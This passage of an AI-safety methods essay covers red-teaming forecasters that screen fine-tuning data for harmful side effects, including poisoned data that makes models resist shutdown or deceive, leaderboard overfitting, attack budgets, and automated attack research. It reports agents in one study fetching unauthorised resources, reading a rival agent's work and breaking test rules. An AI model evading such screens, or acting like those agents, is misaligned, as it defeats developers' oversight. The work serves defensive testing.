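| 5 | 30.5 | 160.0 | 16.0% |

If this continued, every dataset would eventually pass and the harmful share would return to 20%, its level without any forecaster. Nobody in this example is trying to deceive the developer, and the suppliers learn nothing from one round to the next.

Useful revisions would lower the harmful share a lot. If each revision fixed half of the flagged harmful datasets, the share would settle at 8%, not much higher than if the developer discarded them. The developer therefore needs to know whether revisions remove the cause of the harm or only the signs of it, and can't find out by running the same forecaster again.

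Suppliers who do learn from the verdicts would get harmful data through faster. How much faster depends on whether success with one version carries over to the next. In an early form of the search by Ye and colleagues, a new dataset plan's score had a correlation of only 0.03 with the score of the plan it came from, so the search was little better than random draws. Changes to the search raised the correlation to 0.36. In the main runs, the best score for data that make a model resist shutdown rose from 0.41 to 0.76 over 40 generations. (The score combines how harmless the data look to the judges with how strongly they produce the behavior.)

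### Reusing a held-out test

Statisticians have studied the same problem in held-out test sets, the examples set aside to check a model after training. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a label chosen at random, so no model could be right more than half the time on new data.

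The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a model. On the held-out set, this model appeared to be more than 63% accurate. The analyst had followed a common procedure in good faith, but used the held-out examples both to choose the attributes and to check the result. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that this kind of feedback makes the model depend on the held-out data, so the usual confidence bounds no longer apply.

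Participants in a competition can overfit to the leaderboard when they submit many models and see a score each time. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that under ordinary scoring, the leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt propose releasing a new score only when a submission clearly beats the participant's previous best, which makes the error grow far more slowly. They found little overfitting in the real competition they examined, so participants who aren't attacking the leaderboard may do much less damage than the theory allows. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that caused severe overfitting under Blum and Hardt's method when the held-out sample was small.

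AlignmentForecastBench draws its test questions from only a few pairings of a model with a dataset. If designers keep adjusting forecasters to score better on those questions, the scores will probably overstate how well the forecasters do on new data, even before anyone attacks them.

Dwork and colleagues offer two ways to reuse held-out data more safely. One adds random noise to the answers and stops once the analyst has overfitted too many times. The other gives only yes-or-no verdicts and limits the number of failures. Suppose any question chosen in advance has at most a 0.1% chance of giving a misleading result. After nine verdicts there are 512 possible histories, and an analyst could choose a different tenth question for each, so the chance of a misleading result could be as high as 51%. If the analyst must stop after two failures, only 46 histories are possible and the chance is at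 most 4.6%.

These guarantees assume that the held-out examples are a random sample. Because a forecaster's blind spots are not a random sample, a developer can't use the guarantees to calculate the risk of a resubmitted dataset. The developer can still give suppliers less to learn from by returning verdicts without probabilities or reasons, limiting resubmissions, and checking revised data with a forecaster whose verdicts the supplier has never seen. But an honest supplier who learns only that a batch failed will have little idea how to repair it.

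## How should a red team build and verify its attack data?

A red team attacking a forecaster has to show two things about each dataset: that the forecaster passes it, and that training on it really produces the target behavior. A forecast is quick and cheap to get, but confirming the behavior takes training runs, and mistakes there can make a forecaster look better or worse than it is. A sound test would go through these steps:

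1. State what the attacker wants, knows, may change and can spend.
2. List the forecaster's assumptions and choose which ones to test.
3. Set an objective that includes the forecaster's own score.
4. Build candidate datasets.
5. Train the target model on each one and measure the behavior before and after.
6. Repeat the training with new random seeds.
7. Score the results with held-out judges, meaning evaluators that took no part in building the data.
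8. Put harmless datasets through the same process.
9. Report every attempt, including the failures.

Nobody seems to have done all of this for a named forecaster. The largest project to have done most of it is DSSE-1, the collection of 6,575 datasets that Ye and colleagues published. (DSSE stands for "datasets with surprising side effects".)

### The threat model and the assumptions

Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim about a defense is often either impossible to disprove or trivially false. A threat model for the decomposed forecaster of Chen and colleagues might describe an attacker who wants to make the open model Qwen3.5-9B more deceptive and has a full copy of the forecaster. The attacker could write all 1,000 examples of a dataset that has to teach business advice, and could pay for 200 training runs. A red team that succeeds only with 5,000 examples has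 learned something useful, but it hasn't disproved the claim being tested.

The threat model should also state what the defender lacks. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a paper on auditing finished models for poisoning, specifies that the auditor has neither the poisoned examples nor any input known to trigger the attack. For a test of a forecaster, the threat model should state whether the forecaster's designers have already seen data from the same red team.

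The next step is to list the assumptions that must hold for the forecaster to work. The decomposed forecaster depends on at least five.

| Assumption | What the red team would vary |
|---|---|
| The 100 to 200 examples that the auditor reads represent all 1,000 | How many examples carry the effect |
| A language model can recognize what is wrong with the data | Whether the effect is visible in the text |
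| Data that cause one bad behavior usually cause several | Whether the effect is broad or narrow |
| A formula fitted to weaker models also works for stronger ones | The target model |
| Someone has put the behavior on the forecaster's list | The behavior |

The last assumption can fail even without an attacker. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used persona vectors for eight traits to compare two ways of teaching a model false facts. Only the sycophancy vector distinguished the two methods on all seven facts, and its result was hard to interpret as a clear sign of misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* notes that a persona-vector detector can't flag a dataset whose fault nobody anticipated.

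Testing a defense's assumptions one at a time shows which ones matter. Thota and Nilizadeh did this for their two defenses of summarization models. Varying how strongly the poisoned examples influenced the model weakened their data screen the most. Mixing several kinds of tampering, so that no single sign revealed the poison, reduced the screen's recall by only 4.5 percentage points. Their audit of finished models, which edits the opening sentences of documents, still worked when they edited the middle and end instead. A red team on a small budget should start with the assumptions that the attacker in its threat model could realistically violate.

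### What to search for

Ye and colleagues looked for small datasets, mostly of 150 prompts with responses, that would bring out one of eight behaviors in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The behaviors included threatening the user, resisting shutdown and preferring academic careers. A good dataset had to meet three objectives:

- **Elicitation:** training on the data makes the model show the behavior more often. A judge rates the trained model's answers to 75 to 96 questions from 0 to 1, and the average must be above the likely range for the untrained model.
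- **Naturalness:** the data look like ordinary fine-tuning data. A judge compares pairs of datasets and picks the more realistic one, and the results give each dataset a rating like a chess player's.
- **Surprisingness:** a reader would not predict the behavior. Language models read the data and try to name the side effect, and the dataset scores higher the more they fail.

Elicitation and naturalness match parts of the formal problem that an attacker faces. Elicitation is the increase in the behavior, and naturalness limits which datasets the attacker may submit. Surprisingness takes the place of the forecast, so DSSE-1 is only partly adaptive. In the evolutionary search, the reader that the data had to fool was Gemma 4 31B, a cheap general-purpose model from Google that Ye and colleagues had prompted to judge the data. It wasn't built as a forecaster or fitted to the results of earlier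 training runs. Some of their other search methods didn't use a reader of whole datasets. DSSE-1 therefore can't show how often an attacker could fool the decomposed forecaster or a method that measures the model's internal activity.

In a fully adaptive attack, which nobody appears to have published, the red team would choose one forecaster, freeze it and its threshold, and use its score in the search for attack data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* used the filters as constraints on the attack, so any data that met the constraints would get through. A forecaster built on language models gives a weaker guarantee because its answer can change each time it reads the same data. The red team should get fresh forecasts for its final datasets, or it may count a lucky low forecast as a success.

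The red team also has to decide how to weigh the forecast against the strength of the effect. In DSSE-1, the evolutionary search used this score:

score = *H*^0.8 × *E*^0.2

*H* measures how harmless the data look to the judges, and *E* measures how strongly the trained model shows the behavior. Both range from 0 to 1. A dataset with *H* = 0.95 and *E* = 0.05 scores 0.53, slightly more than one with 0.5 on both. Ye and colleagues gave *H* more weight because it was harder to raise.

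A red team testing a forecaster has less reason to push the forecast as low as possible. Once a dataset's forecast is below the threshold, lowering it further gains the attacker nothing, so the red team should look for the dataset with the strongest effect among those that pass. If the threat model allows access to the exact forecast, the red team would still use it to see whether a flagged dataset is getting closer to passing.

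### Keeping the search apart from the final score

A search that tries thousands of datasets against one judge will find some that the judge wrongly scores highly, along with good ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. It happened with one of Ye and colleagues' search methods, which trained a model to rewrite data and rewarded it according to a low-compute estimate of the effect. The estimate rose over training for all eight behaviors, but the actual effect, measured by fine-tuning on the rewritten data, peaked and then fell. The effect on the preference for academic careers dropped from 0.163 to 0.077.

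They therefore used Gemma 4 31B to guide the search or check its results, and left the final scoring to Claude Opus 4.8 and three versions of GPT-5.6, which the search had not used. They kept 6,575 (72%) of the 9,119 candidates that four search methods produced.

| Requirement | Datasets left |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 9,119 |
| Effect above the untrained model's range, according to Gemma | 7,809 |
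| Few failed calls to the judge | 7,538 |
| Effect above that range, according to Claude Opus 4.8 | 7,027 |
| At least three answers show the behavior | 6,581 |
| The auditors returned a score | 6,575 |

About half of the rejected datasets had no clear effect even according to Gemma. Claude's threshold removed only 511 more, or 7% of the datasets it applied to, and the two judges' scores correlated at 0.96. This agreement is reassuring about the grading, but Claude graded the same answers from the same trained models, so it couldn't detect when a training run had produced an effect by chance.

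The final judges also overlapped more with one another than with the search. Claude Opus 4.8 both graded the behavior and served as an auditor, and one of the GPT-5.6 models both judged naturalness and guessed side effects. A stricter test would use unrelated models for these jobs, because two judges with the same blind spot could both miss a successful attack.

A red team attacking a named forecaster should use that forecaster when searching for attack data, because the team is trying to fool it and the test would otherwise be static. The team must keep out of the search the judges that decide whether the behavior rose and whether the data serve their stated purpose.

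Badly chosen questions make a measurement misleading even when the judge is independent. Ye and colleagues first measured whether a model encourages drunk driving by having users ask for permission to drive after drinking. But any model that reassures users about everything scored high on this test. In the new version, most questions are about commutes, road trips or evenings out, and the model has to bring up drinking and driving on its own.

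Judges also need repeated trials. When the naturalness judge compared the same two datasets in both orders and gave a clear preference each time, its preference switched in 42% of cases. Ratings based on 16 comparisons per dataset were much more reliable.

### Whether people are fooled too

All three final auditors missed the intended behavior in 20% of the datasets. If they had guessed at random from the list of eight behaviors, all three would have missed it in about 67%, so the auditors could often identify the behavior from the data.

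Some of the misses were arguably right answers, because most of the datasets cause more than one behavior. Ye and colleagues tested this on 540 datasets from DSSE-1.1, a later version covering 18 behaviors. All three auditors missed the intended behavior for 44% of the datasets. The figure fell to 28% when any behavior the data caused counted as correct, but that rule also makes a random guess more likely to be right.

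To check the scores against human judgment, 25 machine learning researchers were recruited, and the 21 who recognized a dataset with openly bad examples were kept. Each read eight other datasets and picked a side effect for each one, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the same task.

| | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behavior that the data caused counts | 63% | 86% | 50% |
| Only the intended behavior counts | 21% | 57% | 12.5% |

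The researchers did only a little better than guessing under either rule. Ye and colleagues chose the first rule after the study, when they discovered how many datasets had several effects. They were right to report both results, but a red team can avoid the problem by measuring every behavior on its list before anyone makes a prediction.

The researchers scored 24 percentage points above chance on datasets that all three model auditors had identified, and 5 points above chance on those that none had. So data that fool language models are usually hard for people too, which somewhat supports using models as judges in the search. This is weaker evidence about forecasters that don't read the text. The 64 datasets were deliberately chosen to range from easy to hard, so 63% is not an estimate for the whole collection.

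### Training again, and on other models

Ye and colleagues retrained on a sample of 540 datasets that had all passed a strict test for the behavior. After the new training run, 66% passed the same test again, and 75% passed the looser test used for DSSE-1. Most of those that failed had shown weak effects the first time.

Selection explains at least part of this, since the evolutionary search alone fine-tuned on about 190,000 datasets and would have kept some that scored well by chance. A red team should therefore use one set of training runs to choose its datasets and another to measure them.

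Ye and colleagues trained two more models on each dataset in the human study and counted a behavior only if both models showed it. This is a good way to rule out flukes, but it undercounts unreliable attacks. A dataset that works in 70% of runs would pass only 49% of the time. The red team should also report the share of new runs in which each dataset worked, because a real attacker usually gets only one run, the developer's.

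The team should then train the exact target model named in the threat model, because a dataset that works on one model may not work on another. Of the DSSE-1 datasets, 72% also worked on all five other models tested. This share varied by behavior, from 55% for encouraging drunk driving to 85% for speaking as if from the 19th century. It was 84% for datasets that all three auditors had identified and 53% for those that none had. These figures may be somewhat too high, since they come from single runs and compare each trained model with its untrained version, and ordinary fine-tuning sometimes produces a difference by itself.

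Draganov and colleagues found that poisoned data meant to instill a hidden preference had very different effects on different models. Data favoring Ronald Reagan led Qwen3-14B to name him in 96% of answers and Gemma 4 12B in 6%. With data favoring Catholicism, the order was reversed, with Qwen at 12% and Gemma at 38%. A result from one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same kind of attack.

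### Harmless controls

Comparing a trained model only with its untrained version can make ordinary data look like an attack. Ye and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning data raised some behaviors above the threshold they had set for DSSE-1. For DSSE-1.1, they fine-tuned 40 models on random samples of ordinary data and required each dataset's effect to exceed those models' average by three standard deviations. Chen and colleagues measure drift in a similar way.

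A control is more informative when it closely matches the attack. Draganov and colleagues poisoned datasets whose stated purpose was to teach a model to answer briefly, and they made a clean version with the same purpose but without the hidden preference. Models trained on the clean version almost never named the favored subject. The researchers also asked models for their *least* favorite person or country, to check whether the training had only made them mention a name more often. They measured answer length to check whether the data still taught brevity.

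The red team should mix the controls in with the attack data and give the forecaster both without labels. A forecaster that flags everything has a miss rate of zero, so the test needs controls to measure false alarms. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues ask designers of defenses that reject suspicious inputs to show how many normal inputs the defense rejects at each threshold.

### Counting the misses

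Suppose a red team builds 200 attack datasets. Training on them changes the model's behavior in 120 cases, and the forecaster passes 30 of those 120. These counts are invented, like the ones in the earlier examples.

| | Flagged | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior changes | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Behavior does not change | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The miss rate is 30 out of the 120 attacks that worked, or 25%. Dividing by all 200 datasets would give 15%, but the other 80 were failed attacks, and the forecaster correctly passed 60 of them. Dividing by the total also makes the forecaster look better when the red team is worse. If the team added 200 more datasets that did nothing, the 15% would fall to 7.5% even though the forecaster had not improved.

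Skipping the repeat runs can cause an error in the other direction. Suppose new seeds show that 20 of the 120 changes were flukes. Those 20 datasets are harmless, so a good forecaster will pass most of them, say 18. If it also passes 12 of the 100 working attacks, its miss rate is 12%. Without the repeat runs, all 30 passed datasets would have counted as misses out of 120, for a miss rate of 25%.

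Even a correct miss rate may not show how many behaviors the attacks cover together. Carlini and colleagues recommend recording, for each image, whether any of the attacks succeeded. A red team can do the same for each behavior, recording whether any approach succeeded. If two approaches each fool the forecaster on five of ten behaviors, their average success rate is 50%, but together they may cover all ten.

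The red team should report how many datasets it tried and lost at each step, as Ye and colleagues do, and which approaches never worked. Otherwise the designers of the next forecaster can't tell whether an approach failed or nobody tried it.

### Checking that the attack works

A red team may find nothing because its attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues list simple checks that have exposed broken attacks on image classifiers, and most of these checks have a counterpart for forecasts.

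| Check | Counterpart for a forecaster |
|---|---|
| An unlimited attack always succeeds | When the forecast doesn't matter, the team can produce the behavior |
| The attack beats a deliberately broken defense | The team can fool a forecaster that reads only the first ten examples |
| A larger allowance never lowers the success rate | A team that may write 500 examples does at least as well as one that may write 50 |
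| More knowledge never lowers the success rate | A team with a full copy of the forecaster does at least as well as one that can only query it |
| The attack works when the defense's randomness is off | The team can fool an auditor that always reads the same 150 examples |

The first check should come before any large search. Some models hardly change even when trained on openly bad data, and if the target is one of them, every attack will fail however poor the forecaster is. The other checks are useful mainly when they fail. For instance, a team that does worse with a full copy of the forecaster than with queries alone is probably not using the copy well.

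A red team should also confirm that its copy of the forecaster reaches the published accuracy on ordinary data before it reports fooling the forecaster. Draganov and colleagues found that filters couldn't reliably remove their poisoned data, even when the filter was a language model given an exact description of the attack. To check that they had built the filters properly, they showed that the same kinds of filter stopped older attacks.

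Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically. A useless defense could satisfy every item, and some of the best defenses of the time missed at least one.

### Who should attack

Carlini and colleagues quote Richard Feynman's warning to scientists that "you are the easiest person to fool." They think the warning applies especially to security, where attacks often fail because of a fixable mistake. An independent red team that wants to win is more likely to find such a mistake than designers who hope their forecaster works.

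The red team still needs the designers' help. Researchers who re-tested a group of image defenses in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them. Designers can save a red team most of that work by handing over working code, the exact prompts and the threshold, as far as the threat model allows. A third group should hold the final judges and the list of controls. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is a useful model, with separate attacking and defending teams and a trial round to find information leaks between them.

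### Handling and releasing the data

Successful attack data are a small hazard because someone could train on them by accident or use them on purpose. Accidental training is more likely if the data end up on the public web, where AI companies collect text. The red team should keep the files encrypted and labeled, restrict access to the models trained on them, and delete those models when the measurements are finished.

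A commercial judge may reject some of the data. OpenAI's interface rejected six of Ye and colleagues' datasets as a possible biological risk, so the auditors never scored them. Test results should list such datasets as missing, because counting them as passed or flagged would distort the result.

Deciding what to publish is harder. Ye and colleagues released all 6,575 datasets with their scores, including some datasets that lead a model to encourage self-harm. They want other researchers to use the collection to test theories of how models generalize and to build tools that screen training data. Releasing everything seems reasonable for DSSE-1, where the datasets are small and the effects often modest. In one example, 3 of 96 answers contained any threat toward the user.

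The case for publishing the data is weaker when they defeat a forecaster that a developer relies on, especially if they also strongly affect a widely used model. The red team could then publish its testing method, all its counts and the forecasts, but give the data only to the forecaster's designers and to researchers who agree to protect them. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that others could use later to check that the data had not been changed.

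A red team has a reason to withhold some of its datasets even when they are harmless enough to publish. Once a dataset is public, designers can fit the next forecaster to it, so a good score on it is much weaker evidence. The team can use the unpublished datasets to test whether a revised forecaster has fixed the underlying weakness or only learned to recognize the published examples.

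## How much computing power is it credible to give the attacker?

Two red teams may reach opposite conclusions about the same forecaster if one can do ten training runs and the other can do ten thousand. A test report therefore has to state the attack budget, which consists of forecaster queries, training runs, computing time and labor.

### What the attacker pays for

Each forecaster query gives the attacker one forecast for one dataset. A query to Manipulating Data Features (MDF), which adds the data's average hidden state to the untrained model, takes several minutes on a GPU. With Chen and colleagues' decomposed forecaster, the attacker mostly pays fees for the language models that read the data.

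A training run shows whether the data produce the target behavior. An attacker who skips the run can still find data that pass the forecaster, but can't be sure the data will have the intended effect.

Computing time covers both of these, plus the model that writes the data and any substitute for the target model. It needs a separate count because training a small model takes far less computing time than training a large one.

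Labor can come from people or from AI systems. Ye and colleagues list five earlier projects that together reported 90 datasets with surprising side effects. They attribute the low number to the human work each dataset took, and their own automated search produced thousands.

Which part runs out first probably depends on the attacker:

| Attacker | Tightest limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who posts text on the web | Training runs on the target | Can query a copy of a published forecaster, but has neither the target model nor the training recipe |
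| Contractor who delivers data in batches | Queries, if the forecaster is private | Gets one verdict per delivery, and may lose the contract after too many bad ones |
| Employee | Labor | May have the forecaster and the target, but has to do the work without colleagues noticing |
| AI system that prepares data | Computing time, if the developer limits it | Writes text quickly and cheaply, but runs on the developer's hardware |

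### Should there be a limit at all?

Nasr and colleagues think the tester should not restrict the attacker's computing power. They want to know whether a defense works, and if the attacker has little computing power, a failed attack may show only that the defense is hard to break. They make an exception for defenses like modern ciphers, which are secure because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver. But they argue that a defense does not have this kind of security if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours.

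No known forecaster has anything like a cipher's mathematical protection, so their argument applies, but it is hard to follow in practice. A standard automated attack on language models uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find one short string of text. At MDF's speed, the same number of forecasts would take a single GPU more than three and a half years, not counting any training. A red team can set no limit on computing power, but it will still stop at some point, and a real attacker may be able to go further.

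Another reason to limit the attacker's budget is that a developer may only want to know whether the AI system that prepares its data could beat its forecaster with the resources that system has. The system runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can record every training job and forecaster query. If the system gets five training runs a week, a red team's failure with 500 is some evidence that the system would fail too.

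The bounded claim is only as good as the meter, though, and there are several ways around a meter.

The first way around a compute limit is to rely on work that the limit doesn't count. An AI system can plan an attack by reasoning about published papers, or start from the datasets that Ye and colleagues have already tested and released. It may also see records of the developer's ordinary forecasts and training runs, which provide feedback without using the attacker's compute budget.

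An attacker can also get around a limit on training runs with the target model by searching on small models. Ye and colleagues searched on one small model, and many of the resulting datasets also worked on other models. Such a limit would have left nearly all of that search uncounted.

AI agents have already done some of these things without being told to evade a limit. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers asked agents to improve algorithms for attacking language models. One agent, given only one earlier attack to build on, found another online and downloaded a tiny model to help with its search. A second agent noticed a rival agent using the same GPUs, read its solutions and tried to build on them, until the researchers stopped the run. A third ran out of legitimate improvements and started breaking the test's rules, for example by exceeding the permitted length of the attack text. A red team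 made of AI agents therefore needs someone else to enforce its compute budget.

A meter records what a job costs but not what it is for. If an AI system's normal work includes fine-tuning experiments, a few extra runs will look like part of that work. They will also be a tiny share of the company's total spending. At $2 per GPU-hour, 50 GPU-hours would cost $100. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

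It would not matter if 50 GPU-hours bought very little, but they may be enough.

### The chance of at least one miss

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt ends in a miss, meaning a dataset that passes the forecaster and really does produce the target behavior. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, *n* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

chance of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

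Here *p*, the chance that an attempt produces bad behavior that the forecaster misses, is lower than the forecaster's miss rate because some attempts produce no bad behavior. If 60% of a red team's datasets produce bad behavior and the forecaster misses 25% of those, *p* is 15%.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a miss (*p* = 5%), 14 attempts give a 51% chance of at least one miss, and 59 give a 95% chance. In the running times that Wang and colleagues published for MDF, a forecast for Qwen3-14B and the data that favor pandas took 449 seconds on one A100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, and a training run took 2,519 seconds. One attempt therefore takes 2,968 seconds, and 59 take 48.6 hours.

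| Chance of a miss per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance | GPU-hours for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 | 19 | 16 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 49 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 247 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 2,469 |

These values of *p* are only illustrations, since nobody seems to have measured *p* for any forecaster. The compute needed also depends on the model. With Gemma-3-12b-it, the same 59 attempts would take 132 GPU-hours. These figures leave out writing the data and repeating successful runs with new random seeds. But a sensible attacker would get the forecast first and train only on datasets the forecaster doesn't flag. If it flagged half of the 59, the Qwen attack would take about 28 GPU-hours.

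A day on 100 of these GPUs would allow about 2,900 attempts on Qwen3-14B. Even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, the attacker would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. For target models of this size, the 24-hour cluster that Nasr and colleagues have in mind is a demanding but not excessive test.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the attacker's chances when many attempts rely on the same idea. Suppose a red team has one idea for fooling a forecaster, and there is a 10% chance that the forecaster has the relevant blind spot. If it does, each attempt succeeds half the time. Otherwise every attempt fails. The average chance per attempt is still 5%, but 59 attempts now have only a 10% chance of producing at least one success, not the 95% the formula gives. Further variations on the idea barely raise that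 chance, so the team should use the rest of its budget on different ideas.

In general, if *p* is uncertain but the same for every attempt, the true chance of at least one miss is at most what the formula gives for the average *p*. This is limited comfort to the developer, because if the blind spot exists, the attacker can exploit it repeatedly.

The formula understates the attacker's chances when the attacker learns from failures. Jain, Hartmann and Li measured this in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), using language models as assistants in 21 scenarios, such as reviewing a conference paper or answering support tickets. An attacking model tried to make the assistant break a rule, for example by revealing a password. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the assistant's earlier replies, while the assistant started afresh each round. Three models played both roles, in 945 contests altogether.

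The table shows the percentage of contests that the attacker had won by each round. The last column applies the formula to the first-round success rate.

| Rounds | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All | All, if rounds were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
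| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 4.7% |

A one-round test would have found no weakness in Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. With 15 rounds, attackers beat both models in dozens of contests.

The first-round rate is based on only three successes, so the last column is imprecise. A separate experiment gives better evidence that extra attempts help because the attacker can learn from them. On three of the scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that history also had 15 attempts each, but won none of 36.

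Memory helped the defender too. In another experiment, attackers won 57% of contests against an assistant with no memory of earlier rounds and 31% against one that remembered them. A forecaster that compares each dataset with the supplier's previous submissions might gain a similar advantage, but that would need testing.

Attacking a chat assistant is much quicker than attacking a forecast. These contests against chat assistants lasted less than seven minutes on average, while 15 attempts on a forecast would take about 12 GPU-hours at the rate given above. That is still little enough computing power that a red team has no good reason to stop after one round.

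### Reporting success as a curve

A red team should report how its success grew with its budget, not just a single success rate. It could plot the share of target behaviors for which it had found at least one verified miss against the number of training runs it had used. It should draw separate curves for queries, GPU-hours and labor, because a developer may be able to limit one of these and not the others. A reader who thinks the real attacker could carry out at most 50 training runs can then look up the result at 50, even if the team went on to 1,000.

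The curve also shows whether the team stopped too early. Jain and colleagues stopped after 15 rounds to save computing power, when the attackers' success was still rising. The ranking of the defenders can also change with the number of rounds. After three rounds, attackers had beaten Claude Opus 4.6 more often than GPT-5.4, but after 15 rounds they had beaten GPT-5.4 more often. The final difference was not statistically significant, so neither model was clearly safer, but a test with only one cutoff could easily have made one look safer.

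Each curve describes only one attacker. With the same 15 rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 won 17% of its contests as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won 5%. Together, all three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker found alone, in three times as many contests. A red team should therefore name the people or models that did the work, and run several separate campaigns if it can. With only one campaign, a lucky early success or a bad idea pursued for weeks could determine the shape of the whole curve.

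### Estimating what a larger attack would find

A real attacker may have a much larger budget than the red team. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate rare failures from a small sample. For example, they wanted to predict whether any of 100,000 attempts to get dangerous information from a model would work, given 100 attempts that had failed.

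An attempt that fails once may still have a small chance of working. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance, *p*, for each query in the sample and convert it to a score:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*

Here 1/*n* is the share of queries that score at least *ψ*, and *a* and *b* are the fitted constants. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the most dangerous query among a much larger number. The chance that at least one of the *n* queries succeeds is then:

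1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a different *p* for each attempt. When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They did not test extrapolations beyond a factor of about 1,000.

Applying this to training data would take a lot of compute, because a red team would have to train on a dataset many times to estimate its *p*. At the rate for Qwen3-14B, 100 training runs on each of 100 datasets would take about 7,000 GPU-hours. It might take less compute to start with datasets already known to produce the behavior and measure how close their forecasts come to the threshold. The lowest forecasts could then suggest how many more datasets the team would need before one passed. Nobody appears to have tried either version.

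The more serious problem is that the method assumes later attempts will come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt, and they acknowledge that real ones may. An attacker who thinks of a new strategy is no longer drawing from the old distribution, so the fitted line is of little use for predicting what will happen. Ready-made attacks almost never worked against MetaSecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injections, but tailored ones nearly always did, and more data on the ready-made attacks would not have revealed this.

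The estimate is therefore best understood as what more of the same attack would achieve, which can still help a red team plan. Jones and colleagues used their method to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The method gave the right choice in 63% of cases, and in 79% of those where the choice made a large difference.

### AI systems that do attack research

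Attackers used to need human experts to devise new strategies, so labor limited what they could do. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but that conclusion now looks too strong.

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could break published image defenses on their own. According to *Claudini*, the best agents broke 21% of real defenses and 75% of simpler ones built as exercises.

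A year later, the agents in *Claudini* were improving on the experts' methods. They started with a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms, then repeatedly proposed a new one, tested it with a fixed amount of computation and used the result to plan the next. Each run lasted about 100 experiments. Against an OpenAI model that screens text for safety violations, the best new algorithm succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best existing one. Against the largest version of MetaSecAlign, the best new algorithm succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best existing one. The agents had developed the algorithm used against MetaSecAlign on three unrelated and much smaller models, using a different task, so a developer watching only the large model would have seen none of the preparation.

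The agents still relied heavily on human work, mostly recombining published ideas and doing much worse without the library. They had full access to the models' internals and got a precise score after every experiment. Someone attacking a forecast has fewer published methods to start from and has to do a training run to get each score, which is noisy. The results therefore don't show that an agent could beat a forecaster in 100 experiments.

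*Claudini* nevertheless argues that any new defense should at least survive this kind of automated research, and calls its results a lower bound on what agents can do. The same requirement seems right for forecasters. The search by Ye and colleagues already automates much of the process.

### Why a credible budget goes out of date

AI labor is also getting cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

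The exact rate at which the price of AI performance falls is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of about 3-fold and 25-fold a year for two mathematics tests. Roodman and Bye find that the decline slows, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to about 5-fold two years later. One reader commented that the cost of finished, checked work has probably fallen more slowly than the cost of answering test questions. This applies to attack data, because checking them requires training runs, and the price of computing has fallen much more slowly than the price of AI performance.

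The budget assumed for an attacker can become unrealistically low within a year. An attacker who can afford 100 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If the whole cost of an attempt fell 13-fold, the same money would buy 1,300 attempts and raise that chance to 73%. Training costs will probably keep the real increase smaller, but better models may also raise each attempt's chance of success.

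A red team should therefore date its results, name the models it used, and state its budget in queries, training runs and GPU-hours as well as dollars. A developer that plans to rely on a forecaster for a year should base the budget on what an attacker could afford at the end of that year. If the developer expects AI labor to become 13 times cheaper by then, it should give the red team 13 times as much AI labor as an attacker could afford today.

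## What does a passing result establish?

Suppose a red team has a full copy of a forecaster and fails to fool it in 500 training runs. This result shows only that this team, with this knowledge and this many runs, found no dataset that passed the forecaster and also increased any of the listed behaviors in this target model under this training recipe. It does not establish that the forecaster is secure in general.

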